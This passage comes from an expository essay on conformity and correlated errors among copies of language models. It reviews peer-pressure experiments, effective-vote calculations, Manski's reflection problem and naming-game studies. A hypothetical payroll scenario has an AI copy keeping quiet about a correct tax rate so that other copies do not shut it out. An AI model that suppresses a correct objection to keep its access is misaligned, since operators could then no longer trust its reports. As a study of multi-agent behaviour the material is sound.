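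Each model first answered a question alone. If it was right, the researchers asked it the same question again in a fresh context, below answers they had written for seven fictional peers. All seven peers chose the same wrong option and gave no reasons. The conformity rate is the share of these questions on which the model switched to the peers' wrong answer. Switching to a different wrong answer does not count.

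In some conditions the prompt also assigned the model and its peers to groups, labeled Blue and Green, AI and human, or the model's own family and GPT. The design follows a 1990 experiment by Abrams and colleagues, who had people answer in front of an obviously wrong majority from either their own group or another one. The figures for models in this table are averages over the three pairs of labels.

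| Who gives the wrong answer | People (Abrams and colleagues) | Models, answer only | Models, reasoning step by step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peers without group labels | 32% | 13.3% | 6.7% |
| The subject's own group | 58% | 16.7% | 8.1% |
| Another group | 8% | 7.6% | 5.6% |

The models' rates move in the same directions as the human ones, but the pull of the model's own group is weak. It added about 3.5 percentage points in models, compared with 26 in people. Discounting outsiders had a larger effect in the models, at 5.6 points. The models show little of the strong pull that would be expected in people with a need to belong.

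Each model also tended to conform most on the tasks that the other eleven found hardest. This is what we would expect if it used its peers' answers as evidence when it understood the question poorly.

### The ally who doesn't help

In Asch's experiments, most of the conformity disappeared when the participant had a single ally. The usual explanation is that people find it much easier to disagree when they are not the only one.

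Weighing evidence would produce a smaller drop. Suppose that a copy treats every peer's answer as independent evidence of the same weight $w$. Seven wrong peers give the wrong answer a lead of $7w$. If one of the seven switches to the right answer, the lead is

$$6w - w = 5w,$$

which is smaller but still considerable. A copy that feared standing alone should conform far less with one ally, and a copy that weighed evidence should conform somewhat less.

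On average, having an ally had no clear effect on the models' conformity. Without group labels, conformity was 13.3 per cent with no ally and 14.1 per cent with one, a difference well within chance. When the majority came from the model's own group, conformity was 16.7 per cent without an ally and 16.4 per cent with an ally from that group. This is the study's best evidence against normative pressure, because an ally relieves that pressure in people. It is not conclusive, since a model might imitate the human fear of rejection without imitating the relief that an ally brings.

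The average combines different patterns in larger and smaller models. In the four largest, with at least 27 billion parameters, conformity fell with each added ally, from 7.1 per cent to 6.0, 4.3 and 1.3, and then almost to zero. This looks like a reasonable use of evidence. In the smaller models, conformity rose slightly with the first ally and fell steeply only as the allies approached a majority of the seven, which looks more like siding with the larger group.

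### Blue and Green

Conformity to a wrong majority was 16.4 per cent when the majority shared the model's colour label and 4.2 per cent when it had the other colour. This difference is a problem for the view that conformity is purely informational, because the labels "Blue" and "Green" don't indicate who is good at science questions, and a model that only weighed evidence should ignore them.

A defender of the informational account could answer that the models treat the answers as evidence but misjudge how reliable the sources are. Human writing often shows people trusting insiders, so a model may have learned to read "same group" as "more reliable". Another test by Soffer and colleagues gives this some support. They labelled the peers as having or lacking a safety credential and, in one version, did not tell the model whether it had the credential itself. Conformity was 19.6 per cent with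 a credentialed majority and 6.2 per cent with an uncredentialed one. This gap is slightly larger than the one between Blue and Green, and membership cannot explain it because the prompt had not put the model in either group.

An informational explanation of conformity does not easily explain the effect of allies from the other group. When such an ally gave the right answer against a wrong majority from the model's own group, conformity rose to 21.4 per cent. In the version with AIs and humans, models were more likely to side with six mistaken AIs when one human gave the right answer than to side with seven mistaken AIs. The informational explanation works only if models treat an outsider's support for an answer as evidence against it, even when they have just reached that answer alone. A simpler explanation is that the group label triggers a pattern the model learned from text about rival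 groups. Soffer and colleagues suggest this under the heading "Bias without a Motive", noting that a model has no reputation to protect and loses nothing by standing alone.

The comparison of model families is the closest the study comes to testing a group of copies, though models of the same family are not copies. A wrong majority from the model's own family raised conformity from 13.3 to 16.4 per cent. Ten of the twelve models moved in that direction, but the increase was not statistically significant ($p = 0.086$). Soffer and colleagues note that it becomes significant without Llama-3.2-3B, which conformed on 40.8 per cent of questions even without labels. But they chose to exclude that model after seeing the results, so favouritism towards one's own family remains unproven. Models did conform significantly less to another family, at 6.9 per cent when the wrong peers were labelled as GPT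 models. On this evidence, adding one agent from another company to a group of copies may matter more than how alike the copies are.

Reasoning step by step halved conformity and made most label effects too small to detect. When a model has to answer with a single letter, its context contains seven votes for C and nothing in favour of another answer. If it works through the problem first, its own working becomes part of the context and can outweigh the votes. The colours still had a small effect. One kind of ally, a member of the model's own group, now lowered conformity to another group's wrong majority from 5.6 to 3.9 per cent.

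### BenchForm and a track record within one session

The peers in Soffer and colleagues' study had no track record, but an earlier benchmark, BenchForm, tests peers who do. In *Do as We Do, Not as You Think*, Weng, Chen and Wang (2025) used it to test eleven models on 3,299 difficult multiple-choice questions. Each model answered alone, then after six peers who all answered correctly, and then after six who all answered incorrectly. In a version called Trust, the peers gave right answers for several rounds and a wrong one in the last. In Doubt, they gave wrong answers for several rounds and a right one in the last. Nobody told the model which answers were correct.

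Weng and colleagues measured how many of the questions a model got right alone it then got wrong when answering among peers. For the largest model in each of five series, the average was 23.5 per cent with wrong peers and no history, 31.3 per cent under Trust and 47.2 per cent under Doubt. They call all three conformity rates, but the term does not fit Doubt, because the peers there are right in the last round. A model that goes wrong has abandoned its own answer, which was also the majority's. If it wanted approval, it could have repeated that answer. The Doubt result looks much more like distrust of a source with a bad record, and the higher rate under Trust than with no history looks like confidence in a source with a good one.

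The benchmark also supports the finding that a lone ally does not reliably help. In the Trust version, Qwen2-72B went wrong more often when one of the six peers dissented (39.9 per cent) than when all six agreed (30.0 per cent). Asking a model to double-check its answer does not reliably help either. Under Trust, doing so lowered Llama3-70B's rate from 44.4 to 22.8 per cent but raised Qwen2-72B's from 30.5 to 45.0 per cent.

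The models' own explanations do not establish why they conformed. Weng and colleagues asked two models to explain their answers in cases where they had conformed. Llama3-70B reported being influenced by the others in 160 of its 254 cases, and Qwen2-72B in 7 of its 260. This gap probably reflects differences in how the models describe themselves more than differences in how they reached their answers.

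### Whether training rewards agreement

One objection is that developers already penalize disagreement during training. After the first stage, they reward a model for answers that people like, and one known result is sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. A model that has learned to please might give way to other copies of itself for the same reason.

This has three difficulties as the main explanation. Soffer and colleagues observe that training rewarded models for pleasing the user, while a peer is a third party whose approval brought no reward. A wish to please also doesn't explain why models agreed less with a Green majority than with an unlabelled one. And models that had learned to agree with people should have followed human majorities most, but they followed wrong AIs on 17.4 per cent of questions and wrong humans on 11.8 per cent. Training may still explain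 why models didn't discount human majorities as they did those of other outsiders, although Soffer and colleagues also suggest that the models took the unlabelled peers for humans.

A comparison of models before and after this later training supports the same conclusion. Anagnou and Salge report, from an experiment by Zhu and colleagues, that the training reduced conformity sharply in Gemma-2 and Llama-3 and slightly in Mistral and Qwen2. They infer that the models acquired a stake in agreement from the human text of the first stage. They may be right, but the models could also have conformed without any such stake, real or emulated. A model that has had only the first stage of training predicts how text continues, and after a list of identical answers the most likely next line is the same answer again.

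Even if training rewarded agreement with peers, that reward ended when training did. It could explain why a copy tends to agree, just as evolution explains why people fear exclusion, but it would not give the copy anything to lose today.

### When exclusion costs a copy its task

In some deployments, even a short-lived copy loses something when other copies exclude it. Suppose the payroll copies share a folder, A and B control who can open it, and they shut C out after an argument about a tax rate. C has instructions to finish the payroll by the evening, and now it can't. The loss occurs within the session, so it doesn't depend on any copy remembering the argument the next day. If C can predict that it will be shut out, it has a reason to keep quiet about the tax rate.

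The experiments with scripted peers all lack stakes, because a line of text can't take away a model's access to anything. Anagnou and Salge argue that a group has a norm only if its members can affect what is at stake for one another. They describe a study by Vallinder and Hughes that met this condition. Twelve agents running the same model decided how much to give one another over twelve rounds, and in one version they could also spend resources to punish a partner. Copies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet punished sparingly and ended up somewhat better off, while copies of Gemini 1.5 Flash punished so much that they lost resources. Having identical weights evidently did not stop copies from harming one another or responding to the harm. The agents cared about resources because the prompt told them to collect as many as possible, so the study does not show what copies would compete for without that instruction.

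A copy that gives in to keep its access fits the definition of normative influence, because it is avoiding rejection. But its motive would be much narrower than a person's. If the operator guaranteed C's access to the folder, C would have no further reason to hold back, while a person with a guaranteed job may still dread being ignored at lunch. Anagnou and Salge propose a similar test, in which researchers remove the agents' means of rewarding or punishing one another and see whether the behaviour stops. They add that researchers should measure what agents do rather than what they write, since a model may apologise and promise to change after a punishment and then carry on as before.

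Copying can reduce the harm of exclusion. If C's goal is for the payroll to be finished, no matter who finishes it, the operator can repair most of the damage of excluding C by starting another copy with C's context and a key to the folder. An agent may even accept exclusion for the sake of the common task, and some of the OpenAI agents in July 2026 took risks with their own tasks to help others. Low rank can harm C in the same limited way. If A and B ignore C because its instructions call it the junior reviewer, and C is right about the tax rate, the payroll will be wrong and C's goal will not be met. C would lose nothing if A made the same objection and got the credit.

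## Why copies agree without influencing one another

Suppose an operator asks three copies the same payroll question in separate sessions, and all three use last year's tax rate. No copy has seen another's answer, so none can have deferred or conformed. They made the same mistake because they have the same weights, which make that rate a likely answer. Such errors are correlated, meaning that the copies make mistakes on the same cases more often than they would by chance, whether or not they communicate.

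Correlated errors make unanimity weak evidence that an answer is true. If both answers to a yes-or-no question are equally likely beforehand and each member of a group is right 80 per cent of the time, one "yes" makes the odds 4 to 1 that yes is correct. If three members answer independently and all say yes, the odds are 4 × 4 × 4, or 64 to 1. If the three always make the same mistakes, the second and third answers add no evidence and the odds stay at 4 to 1.

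Unanimity is also weak evidence of conformity. If the three copies had talked first, an observer might have concluded that two of them followed the third, even though all three would have given the same answer without talking. The usual vocabulary encourages this mistake. In *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy*, Liu, Kong and Pei (2026) write that agents with the same model and prompt often fail in the same ways, and call this "groupthink". Psychologists use that word for groups whose members keep their doubts to themselves to preserve harmony, but these agents can fail together without exchanging a message.

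### How many votes nine judges are worth

Survey statisticians have long had a correction for this problem, because people from the same household or village tend to give similar answers. Give each of $n$ members an error score, 1 when wrong and 0 when right, with variance $v$. Let $r$ be the average correlation between two members' scores. It is 0 if one member's mistakes tell us nothing about another's, and 1 if they always go wrong on the same cases. The variance of the group's average score is then

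$$\frac{v}{n}\,[1+(n-1)r].$$

An average over $m$ independent members would have a variance of $v/m$. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of votes,

$$m = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}.$$

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied this to nine language models from seven families, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each model read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or left it open. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and the label that most of them chose counted as correct. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.391, so the panel was worth

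$$\frac{9}{1+8\times 0.391} = 2.18$$

votes. Adding more judges of the same kind would never bring it above $1/0.391$, or about 2.6.

All nine judges agreed on 319 pairs and were wrong on 9.1 per cent of them. If they had erred independently, the figure would have been about 0.02 per cent. The panel's majority was right 72.0 per cent of the time, and the best single judge was right 71.8 per cent of the time. Kohli estimates that independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94 per cent, even allowing for some pairs being harder than others. Rewording the prompt, reversing the order of the labels or raising the temperature to 0.5 left the effective number of independent judges between 2.15 and 2.18.

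The "errors" are disagreements with most of those hundred people, who could have been wrong themselves. But Kohli got a similar result, 1.99 effective votes, on a test in which the models chose the better of two chatbot responses and the correct choice did not come from those people. The models worked separately and were not copies, so neither influence nor identical weights can explain the correlation.

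The effective number measures how much statistical information a panel contains, but it does not predict how often the majority will be right. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) makes this point and compares two panels on the same 400 questions. Three leading models from different companies had an error correlation of 0.56, which made them worth 1.41 votes, and their majority was right 93 per cent of the time. Five smaller open-weight models were worth 2.77 votes, but their majority was right only about 70 per cent of the time. The smaller models' mistakes were more varied but also much more frequent.

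### Why a larger majority doesn't help

Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, use a model that explains how much error remains however large the group gets. In simplified form, it works like this:

1. Each case has a hidden quality $W$, shared by all members, which we can think of as how misleading the case is.
2. Each member $i$ also has its own random disturbance $\varepsilon_i$. Both $W$ and $\varepsilon_i$ follow a standard bell curve.
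3. The two combine into a score, $Z_i = \sqrt{\rho}\,W + \sqrt{1-\rho}\,\varepsilon_i$, where $\rho$ sets how much of the score is shared.
4. The member is right if its score is below a cut-off, $\Phi^{-1}(p)$, which makes each member right with probability $p$. Here $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $x$.

As the group grows, the members' own disturbances cancel out, but $W$ is the same for everyone and cannot cancel. An unlimited majority is therefore wrong whenever $\sqrt{\rho}\,W$ alone exceeds the cut-off, which happens with probability

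$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{\Phi^{-1}(p)}{\sqrt{\rho}}\right).$$

The table shows this calculation for members who are each wrong 20 per cent of the time.

| Latent correlation $\rho$ | Ordinary correlation $r$ | Error of an unlimited majority |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0% |
| 0.59 | about 0.36 | about 14% |
| 0.84 | about 0.60 | about 18% |
| 1 | 1 | 20% |

The latent $\rho$ is the correlation between members' hidden scores, while the $r$ in the formula for effective votes is the correlation between their visible right and wrong answers, and is usually smaller. Nine members with a latent correlation of 0.84 are worth about 1.5 votes, but mistakenly using 0.84 as $r$ would give 1.2.

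Knowing the right $r$ is not enough to predict how often a majority will be wrong, because that also depends on how the errors are shared. In Liu and colleagues' simpler model, all members give the same verdict on a fraction $r$ of cases and judge the rest independently. With $r$ at 0.60, the majority verdict of an unlimited number of members would be wrong 12 per cent of the time in this model, compared with 18 per cent in Li and Hai's. In both models, adding members cannot remove all the error.

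In Li and Hai's model, unanimous approval can be weaker evidence than near-unanimous approval if members' errors are more strongly correlated on bad proposals than on good ones. In one of their examples, nine approvals out of nine are weaker evidence that a proposal is good than eight out of nine, because a bad proposal that misleads one member tends to mislead them all. The two correlations were nearly equal on average in their data, so this reversal may be uncommon in practice.

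### What 174,384 votes show

To measure these correlations, Li and Hai asked 28 models to approve or reject claims, mathematical solutions, short programs and answers to trick questions. Each model cast four one-word votes on each of 1,557 items, one at a temperature of zero and three at 0.7, for a total of 174,384 votes. The three votes at 0.7 are equivalent to one vote from each of three copies with identical contexts.

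The latent correlation between such votes had a median of 1.00 and a mean of 0.84. Taking the majority of three votes lowered the average loss, a weighted sum of the rates of wrong rejections and wrong approvals, by only 0.001. A typical loss for majority voting in the study was about 0.60. The median is exactly 1.00 partly because the method gives the highest possible value when two sets of votes barely differ. The median also leaves out models that approved or rejected nearly everything. The small gain from voting does not depend on that estimate, and it also suggests that the votes were strongly correlated.

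Open-weight models from different families had an average latent correlation of about 0.6. Different models therefore also share errors, though fewer than copies do. By the formula above, replacing an unlimited group of copies with equally accurate models from different families would cut the group's error from about 18 per cent to about 14 per cent.

Sharing a developer seems to matter much less than sharing weights. After adjusting for ability and type of task, Li and Hai found no clear difference between pairs from one family and pairs from different families. In Kohli's panel, each of the three pairs with the most similar errors combined models from different companies, and the most similar pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Shared training text may partly explain this similarity, but neither study tested it. Ability may also contribute, since Hossain and colleagues found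 that leading models shared far more errors with one another than with weaker models.

### Random sampling

Copies with identical contexts differ in little besides the random choice of tokens. Each copy's tokens are sampled independently, but the copies' errors are still correlated because each question biases all the copies in the same direction.

Sampling makes copies give different answers only when the model's scores for those answers are fairly close. If a wrong answer has a probability of 95 per cent at a temperature of 1, it has a probability of 98.5 per cent at 0.7, and nearly every copy will choose it. When the scores are closer, the copies visibly disagree, but voting may still not help. Suppose the wrong answer has a probability of 77 per cent. A majority of three copies is then wrong 87 per cent of the time, and a majority of a thousand is wrong practically always. The dissenting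 copies are right, but they have the same information as the others.

*Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) defines an extreme case, the self-consistent error, in which the model's most likely answer and fifteen random samples all mean the same thing and are all wrong. An operator who relied on disagreement between copies to detect errors would miss this kind.

Copies agree less on wrong answers when there are many ways to be wrong. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, drew eight answers per problem from two sizes of the model Qwen3 and calculated how often two wrong answers to the same problem matched. With step-by-step reasoning, wrong answers matched about half the time on MATH-500, a set of open-ended mathematics problems, and about a quarter of the time or less on harder problems from the AIME contest. On GPQA, a set of four-option science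 questions, they matched about three quarters of the time, compared with the one third expected if they were spread evenly over the three wrong options.

Althoubi found that copies' wrong answers matched more often with reasoning on, even though longer answers give copies more opportunities to diverge by chance. This happened in all ten comparisons, and the increase was typically about 13 percentage points. But reasoning also made the models wrong less often. The share of problems on which fewer than half of a model's answers were right fell from 37 per cent to 14 per cent.

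Li and Hai measured whether copies go wrong on the same cases, while Althoubi measured whether copies that have both gone wrong choose the same wrong answer. When Li and Hai let five models reason about whether claims matched the evidence, the latent correlation between repeated votes of one model fell from 1.00 to 0.80, though with a wide margin of error (0.60 to 0.98). Kohli also measured errors on the same cases, but between different models, and found that reasoning raised the correlation from 0.391 to 0.456. On this evidence, asking copies to reason is a good way to reduce errors but doesn't reliably make the remaining errors independent.

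### Different prompts

Operators often try to make copies differ by giving them different roles. In *More Debate, Same Evidence*, Ji (2026) had three copies of GPT-5.5 judge whether a text supported a claim, one as a sceptic, one as an advocate and one as a domain expert. The ordinary correlation between two copies' errors ranged from 0.29 to 0.98, depending on the pair of roles and the set of claims. The sceptic and the advocate differed most, while the correlation between the advocate and the expert never fell below 0.67. The highest value came from a set on which the panel rejected almost every claim, so it reflects a shared bias more than shared reasoning about each case. Some of the correlation may also come from the copies reading one another's arguments during the task.

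Ji then tried seven rewritten versions of the roles on 120 new claims. The panel got 49 of the claims wrong with the original prompts and with every rewrite. The best rewrite got every claim right that any of the others did, so combining them would not have helped.

*Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (Yang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of making agents differ, giving them different personas and running them on different models. It used three small models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Groups of identical agents stopped improving at about four members. Sixteen identical agents that voted were right 65.3 per cent of the time on average. Matching that accuracy took eight agents with different personas, four from different models, or two that differed in both. The best accuracy was 66.0 per cent for groups with different personas alone and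 71.5 per cent for groups with different models.

Giving copies different personas changes how they write more than how accurately they answer. On a set of school science questions, Yang and colleagues found that personas made the agents' texts more varied than mixing models did, but raised accuracy by only 0.2 points, compared with 2.5 for mixed models. A reader of the transcripts could easily mistake these differences in style for differences in judgement.

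A persona's effect can also fade while a copy runs alone. Fadel, Fahs and colleagues (2026), in *Redundancy Is Not Independence*, gave 25 copies of one model different personas and opinions, balanced between the two sides of a contested topic. In the solo runs, each copy wrote ten rounds of argument and read only its own previous reply. A separate model scored the position in each text. Across three small models and four topics, the solo copies lost an average of 44 per cent of their initial variance in opinion. Copies that read one another's replies usually lost more, so influence probably contributed too. Without the solo runs, the whole loss in the discussion groups would have looked like the effect of influence.

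Changing the task may make copies differ more than changing the character does. Hossain and colleagues gave each of five models two prompts, one to choose the better of two responses and one to score both and compare the scores. The correlation between a model's errors under the two prompts ranged from −0.18 to 0.28, far lower than most of Ji's values. But some of this difference is probably not useful, because it may come from bias towards a response's position. One of the models, when choosing directly, was right 97 per cent of the time when the better response came first and 26 per cent when it came second. Two copies with opposite biases of this kind would have low or even negative correlation without either judging well.

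### Different information

The most promising way to get useful disagreement between copies is to give them different sources. If one copy doing payroll takes the tax rate from the official tables and another works it out from last month's payslips, their agreement is some evidence that the rate is right, because the two sources could have given different answers. If both read the same tables, the second copy can catch the first copy's slip but cannot discover that the tables are out of date.

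There is little direct evidence on whether separate sources reduce shared mistakes. Ji recommends giving agents different evidence or tools but did not test this. The memory transplants by Alisch and colleagues suggest that what is in the context matters a great deal, but the researchers measured personality, not errors. Separate sources would also not remove every shared mistake. Two copies with the same misunderstanding of what counts as taxable pay could misread different documents in the same way.

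### People who answer separately

*Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) explains that human crowds are often accurate because forecasters make partly independent errors. Averaging cancels those errors and keeps what the forecasters all know. Copies largely lack this independence, so their agreement carries less information than agreement that people reach separately.

In Kohli's data, ten human labels drawn at random were worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes across three sets of sentences or short stories, while the nine models were worth 2.2 to 2.5. The comparison is rough and favours people, because the human majority defined the correct answer, so a mistake that most people made was not counted as a mistake. Human judgements were also far from independent, since ten labels were worth fewer than six votes.

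Contact can make people less independent. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) cites research in which seeing others' predictions reduced the diversity of opinion and could make the crowd less accurate. Keeping people apart until they have answered is therefore a good remedy, and Deutsch and Gerard's subjects made far fewer errors when they first wrote down their own judgements. Keeping copies apart also stops them from influencing one another, but they still answer using the same weights.

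People can lose some independence in a similar way without meeting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* raises the possibility that many forecasters will privately consult the same AI system before they answer. Their forecasts would then look like separate judgements even though part of each came from that system.

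## How to tell influence from shared causes

Forecasters who have all consulted the same AI system can agree as closely as forecasters who have talked to one another, and no one can tell from the forecasts alone which happened. The economist Charles Manski called this the reflection problem. It arises in any group whose members behave alike, and is worst for copies of one model. But with copies, a researcher can test for influence by running the same agent again without its peers, which is impossible with people.

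### Three reasons why members of a group behave alike

Take a school where many pupils drop out. Manski (1993), in *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects*, separated three explanations:

- Members affect one another. A pupil becomes more likely to drop out because others are dropping out. Manski calls this an endogenous effect.
- Members respond to the group's make-up. A pupil becomes more likely to drop out because many classmates come from poor families, whether or not those classmates drop out themselves. This is a contextual effect.
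- Members share a cause. The pupils have the same bad teachers or similar home lives, and would drop out at the same rate if they had never met. This is a correlated effect.

Conformity and deference are endogenous effects. Three copies that use the same outdated tax rate in separate sessions show a correlated effect. A copy would show a contextual effect if it answered more cautiously after reading that its peers were auditors, regardless of what those peers answered.

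In slightly simplified notation, Manski's equation puts all three into one sum:

$$y = \alpha + \beta\,\bar y + \gamma\,\bar z + \delta x + \eta z + u.$$

Here $y$ is one member's behaviour and $\bar y$ is the group's average behaviour. The member's own traits are $z$, the group's average traits are $\bar z$, and the circumstances that everyone in the group shares are $x$. The remainder, $u$, is due to chance and averages zero. The coefficients measure the strength of each effect, with $\beta$ for influence between members, $\gamma$ for the group's make-up and $\delta$ for shared causes.

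The difficulty is that $\bar y$ is just the average of all the members' $y$. Averaging both sides over the group and solving for $\bar y$ gives

$$\bar y = \frac{\alpha + (\gamma+\eta)\,\bar z + \delta x}{1-\beta}.$$

The group's average behaviour therefore depends only on $\bar z$ and $x$, which already appear in the first equation. Data on group behaviour cannot separate $\beta$ from the other two effects without a further assumption.

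Copies with identical instructions have no differing traits, so everything except influence can be combined into one constant $c$, and $\bar y = c/(1-\beta)$. If such copies are wrong 80 per cent of the time, there may be no influence at all ($c = 0.8$, $\beta = 0$), or influence may have doubled an error rate of 40 per cent ($c = 0.4$, $\beta = 0.5$). Both explanations fit perfectly, and observing another thousand groups would not help to tell them apart.

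Some data will even fit a model of pure influence whatever actually caused the behavior. Manski (1991), in the working-paper version of *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects*, showed that this happens when a researcher has recorded only traits that everyone in a group shares. A model with $\beta$ set to 1 and every other cause set to zero then always fits, because it only predicts that members behave, on average, like the average member.

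The reflection problem gets its name from a comparison with a mirror, which Manski (2006) explains in *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences and Life*. A person and their image in a mirror move at almost the same moment. Someone who knew nothing about optics could watch them for years without learning whether the image moves the person, the person moves the image, or something else moves both.

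Whether copies influence each other or share a cause affects how to fix their behaviour. Suppose payroll copies A, B and C all use last year's tax rate. If B and C are following A, giving A the new rate will probably correct all three. If each copy gets the old rate from its weights, B and C may keep using it after A is corrected.

### Running the same agent without its peers

Copies make strongly correlated errors even without contact, so similar behaviour among them is very weak evidence of influence.

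Studies of people face a further obstacle, which Manski's 2006 lecture calls the selection problem. A researcher can see what a graduate earns, but never what the same person would have earned without going to university. Experimenters get around this by randomly assigning people to conditions and comparing averages. Asch learned that people rarely misjudge his lines when alone by testing a separate group of people individually. He could not have tested the same student in both conditions as if for the first time, because the student would have remembered the first test.

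A researcher can test a copy both with and without its peers' messages. After a run with the messages, the researcher starts a new copy with the same weights and otherwise the same context, leaves the messages out, and asks the same question. Because sampling involves chance, one pair of runs proves little, but a few hundred runs of each kind will give both error rates quite precisely.

Removing the peers also removes other things, however. The context becomes shorter, the wrong answer no longer appears in it seven times, and the copy loses any hint that the question is controversial. A single comparison cannot tell which of these mattered. A fuller test would have four arms:

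1. In the solo baseline, the copy answers without seeing any peers. If group members get three rounds to revise their answers, the solo copy should get three rounds too.
2. The copy sees its peers' answers, as it would in the group.
3. The copy sees exactly the same answers, but the prompt credits them to a source that is not a member of any group, such as a database or an old program.
4. The copy and its peers keep the same roles, such as "lead reviewer" and "junior reviewer", but the researcher deletes any instruction to defer.

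The difference between the first two arms is the total effect of seeing the answers. If the third arm produces just as large an effect, the copy is treating the answers as evidence or repeating text it has just read, and it makes no difference that they came from peers. (Deutsch and Gerard described a similar case, in which people trust a measuring instrument.) The source in the third arm has to seem as reliable as the peers, or the comparison will measure how much the copy trusts databases. The fourth arm applies only to groups with ranks. If deference disappears when the order to defer is removed, it was a prompt artifact. The next section examines this possibility through an experiment with senior and junior agents.

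### An invented example

The numbers in this example are made up. An operator asks many copies two payroll questions, first alone and then in groups, and counts how often they choose a particular wrong answer.

| | Wrong alone | Wrong in a group | Difference | Net share of otherwise correct copies that the group misled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which tax rate applies? | 90% | 92% | 2 points | 2 in 10 |
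| Is a travel bonus taxable? | 30% | 80% | 50 points | 5 in 7 |

Only the question about the bonus shows much influence. More of the copies agree on the tax rate, but nearly all of that agreement existed before they met. Someone who saw only the groups would probably mistake the tax rate for the clearer case of conformity.

The small difference on the tax rate does not prove that the copies resist influence, because only 10 per cent of them were right to begin with and the group had few to mislead. With 100 runs in each arm, a gap of 2 points could also easily be due to chance, whereas a gap of 50 points is about eight standard errors. This calculation assumes that the runs are independent. Ten copies that talked to one another are closer to one observation than to ten, so the operator should count groups rather than copies.

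Suppose the operator adds the third arm to the bonus question, crediting the same answers to an old payroll program, and the copies are wrong 76 per cent of the time. Then 46 of the 50 points don't depend on crediting the answers to peers. The remaining 4 could be an effect of the group, or the copies could trust the program slightly less than they trust peers.

### The naming game

In 2025 Ariel Flint Ashery, Luca Maria Aiello and Andrea Baronchelli published an experiment in *Science Advances* on how a population of language models might come to share a convention. They used the naming game, which researchers had already tried with people. A program repeatedly picks two agents at random, and each chooses a name from a list without seeing the other's choice. Both gain 100 points if the names match and lose 50 if they don't. Each agent then learns what its partner chose, and its next prompt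 includes a record of its recent rounds. No agent sees the whole population or is told that one exists.

Each population settled on a single name without central direction. Even when single agents had no preference between the names, populations settled on some names more often than others, which the researchers call collective bias. A small minority of agents that always used a different name could overturn a convention the rest had adopted.

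Barrie and Törnberg raised two objections in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage* (2025). First, the simulation's code makes agents drop every other name from their list after a match, so it is trivial that they choose the matched name again. Second, the test material may have been in the models' training data, a problem called data leakage. That training data includes a great deal about coordination games, so the models might simply reproduce the known result.

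To check this, Barrie and Törnberg showed 14 models the description of the game, ten times each, and asked whether it resembled any known theory, what the best move was after a success, and how the game would end. Most models identified it as a coordination game and recommended repeating the successful choice, but fewer predicted that everyone would converge. Barrie and Törnberg acknowledge that people can have a similar problem, since economics students are more likely than others to reach the textbook outcome in such games.

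Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, answered that the models had recognised the wrong game. When asked, every model they tested took the prompt to describe two players, not a population. Always repeating a successful name works for two players, but in a population it would prevent agreement, because different pairs would settle on different names and keep them. The models' knowledge of the game also gives no reason to prefer one name to another, and it cannot explain why a population would abandon an established name for a committed minority's. In some populations of Llama 3.1 70B, the agents switched conventions even without such a minority.

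The reply is convincing about influence. If 24 copies each chose between two names with equal probability and never learned of one another's choices, the chance that all 24 would choose the same name would be about 1 in 8 million. Shared weights cannot produce agreement on a name when they make each copy equally likely to choose either one, so the copies must be responding to their partners. The committed minority is even better evidence, because the researchers changed what a few members did and the others followed. This is the payroll operator's test of correcting A and seeing whether B and C change.

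Barrie and Törnberg's second objection still applies in a narrower form. If copies match their partners because their training data describes players doing so, training is a shared cause of their readiness to be influenced. The influence would still be real, but it would not show that models develop conventions for the same reasons as people. The models' answers about the game don't settle the question, since a model may describe a strategy that it doesn't follow. Flint Ashery and colleagues concede that training data may shape choices in another standard experiment, the ultimatum game, where most models they asked answered that they based their choices on the published research.

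The naming game doesn't require agents to want status. Each agent is prompted to collect points, which it earns by matching its partner. The agents have no ranks or lasting partners, and nobody can approve or disapprove of them. If a machine that followed the same rules replaced the partner, the agent would have the same reason to match it.

### Group size can overturn a preference

In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2026), Flint, Aiello and colleagues from the same research group then studied how the result depends on the number of agents. They used a two-word version of the game, and all the agents in a population ran on the same model: GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B, Phi-4 or Qwen's QwQ-32B. The researchers chose eleven pairs of words with social meanings, such as "her" and "his", because models were likely to have biases about them.

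Each agent remembers its last five meetings. With two words and at most five meetings, there are only 1,365 possible memories, so the researchers could extract the model's probability of choosing each word given each memory. Most of the simulations then drew from this stored table instead of running the model again, which made it practical to simulate very large populations. Tests with live models gave closely matching results. This version also weakens the first objection to the earlier experiment, because populations nearly always reached agreement even though no rule shortened the list and both words remained available on every turn.

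The solo baseline here is what a copy chooses with an empty memory. Comparing it with 1,000 runs of populations of 24, Flint and colleagues found three patterns:

- Interaction can amplify a preference. Single copies lean towards a word, and populations settle on it more often than the lean alone would suggest.
- It can create one. Single copies of GPT-4o were neutral between "White" and "African", but populations favoured "African".
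- It can reverse one. Single copies of Llama preferred "straight" to "gay", but populations of six or more tended to settle on "gay".

For GPT-4o and the words "White" and "African", the share of populations that settled on "African" rose steadily with size:

| Number of agents | Settled on "African" |
|---|---|
| 3 | 59.9% |
| 10 | 72.0% |
| 100 | 98.1% |
| 1,000 | about 100% |

In a small population, a few chance choices at the start can decide the outcome, but in a large one they cancel out and a small, consistent bias towards one word decides it every time. The population size needed for this ranges from two agents for Llama with "short" and "tall" to around 10,000 for Qwen with "Black" and "White".

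The mathematics of the large population is fairly simple. Let $x_k$ be the share of agents whose current memory is $k$, and let $P_k(i,j)$ be the probability that an agent with memory $i$ has memory $k$ after meeting one with memory $j$. Then

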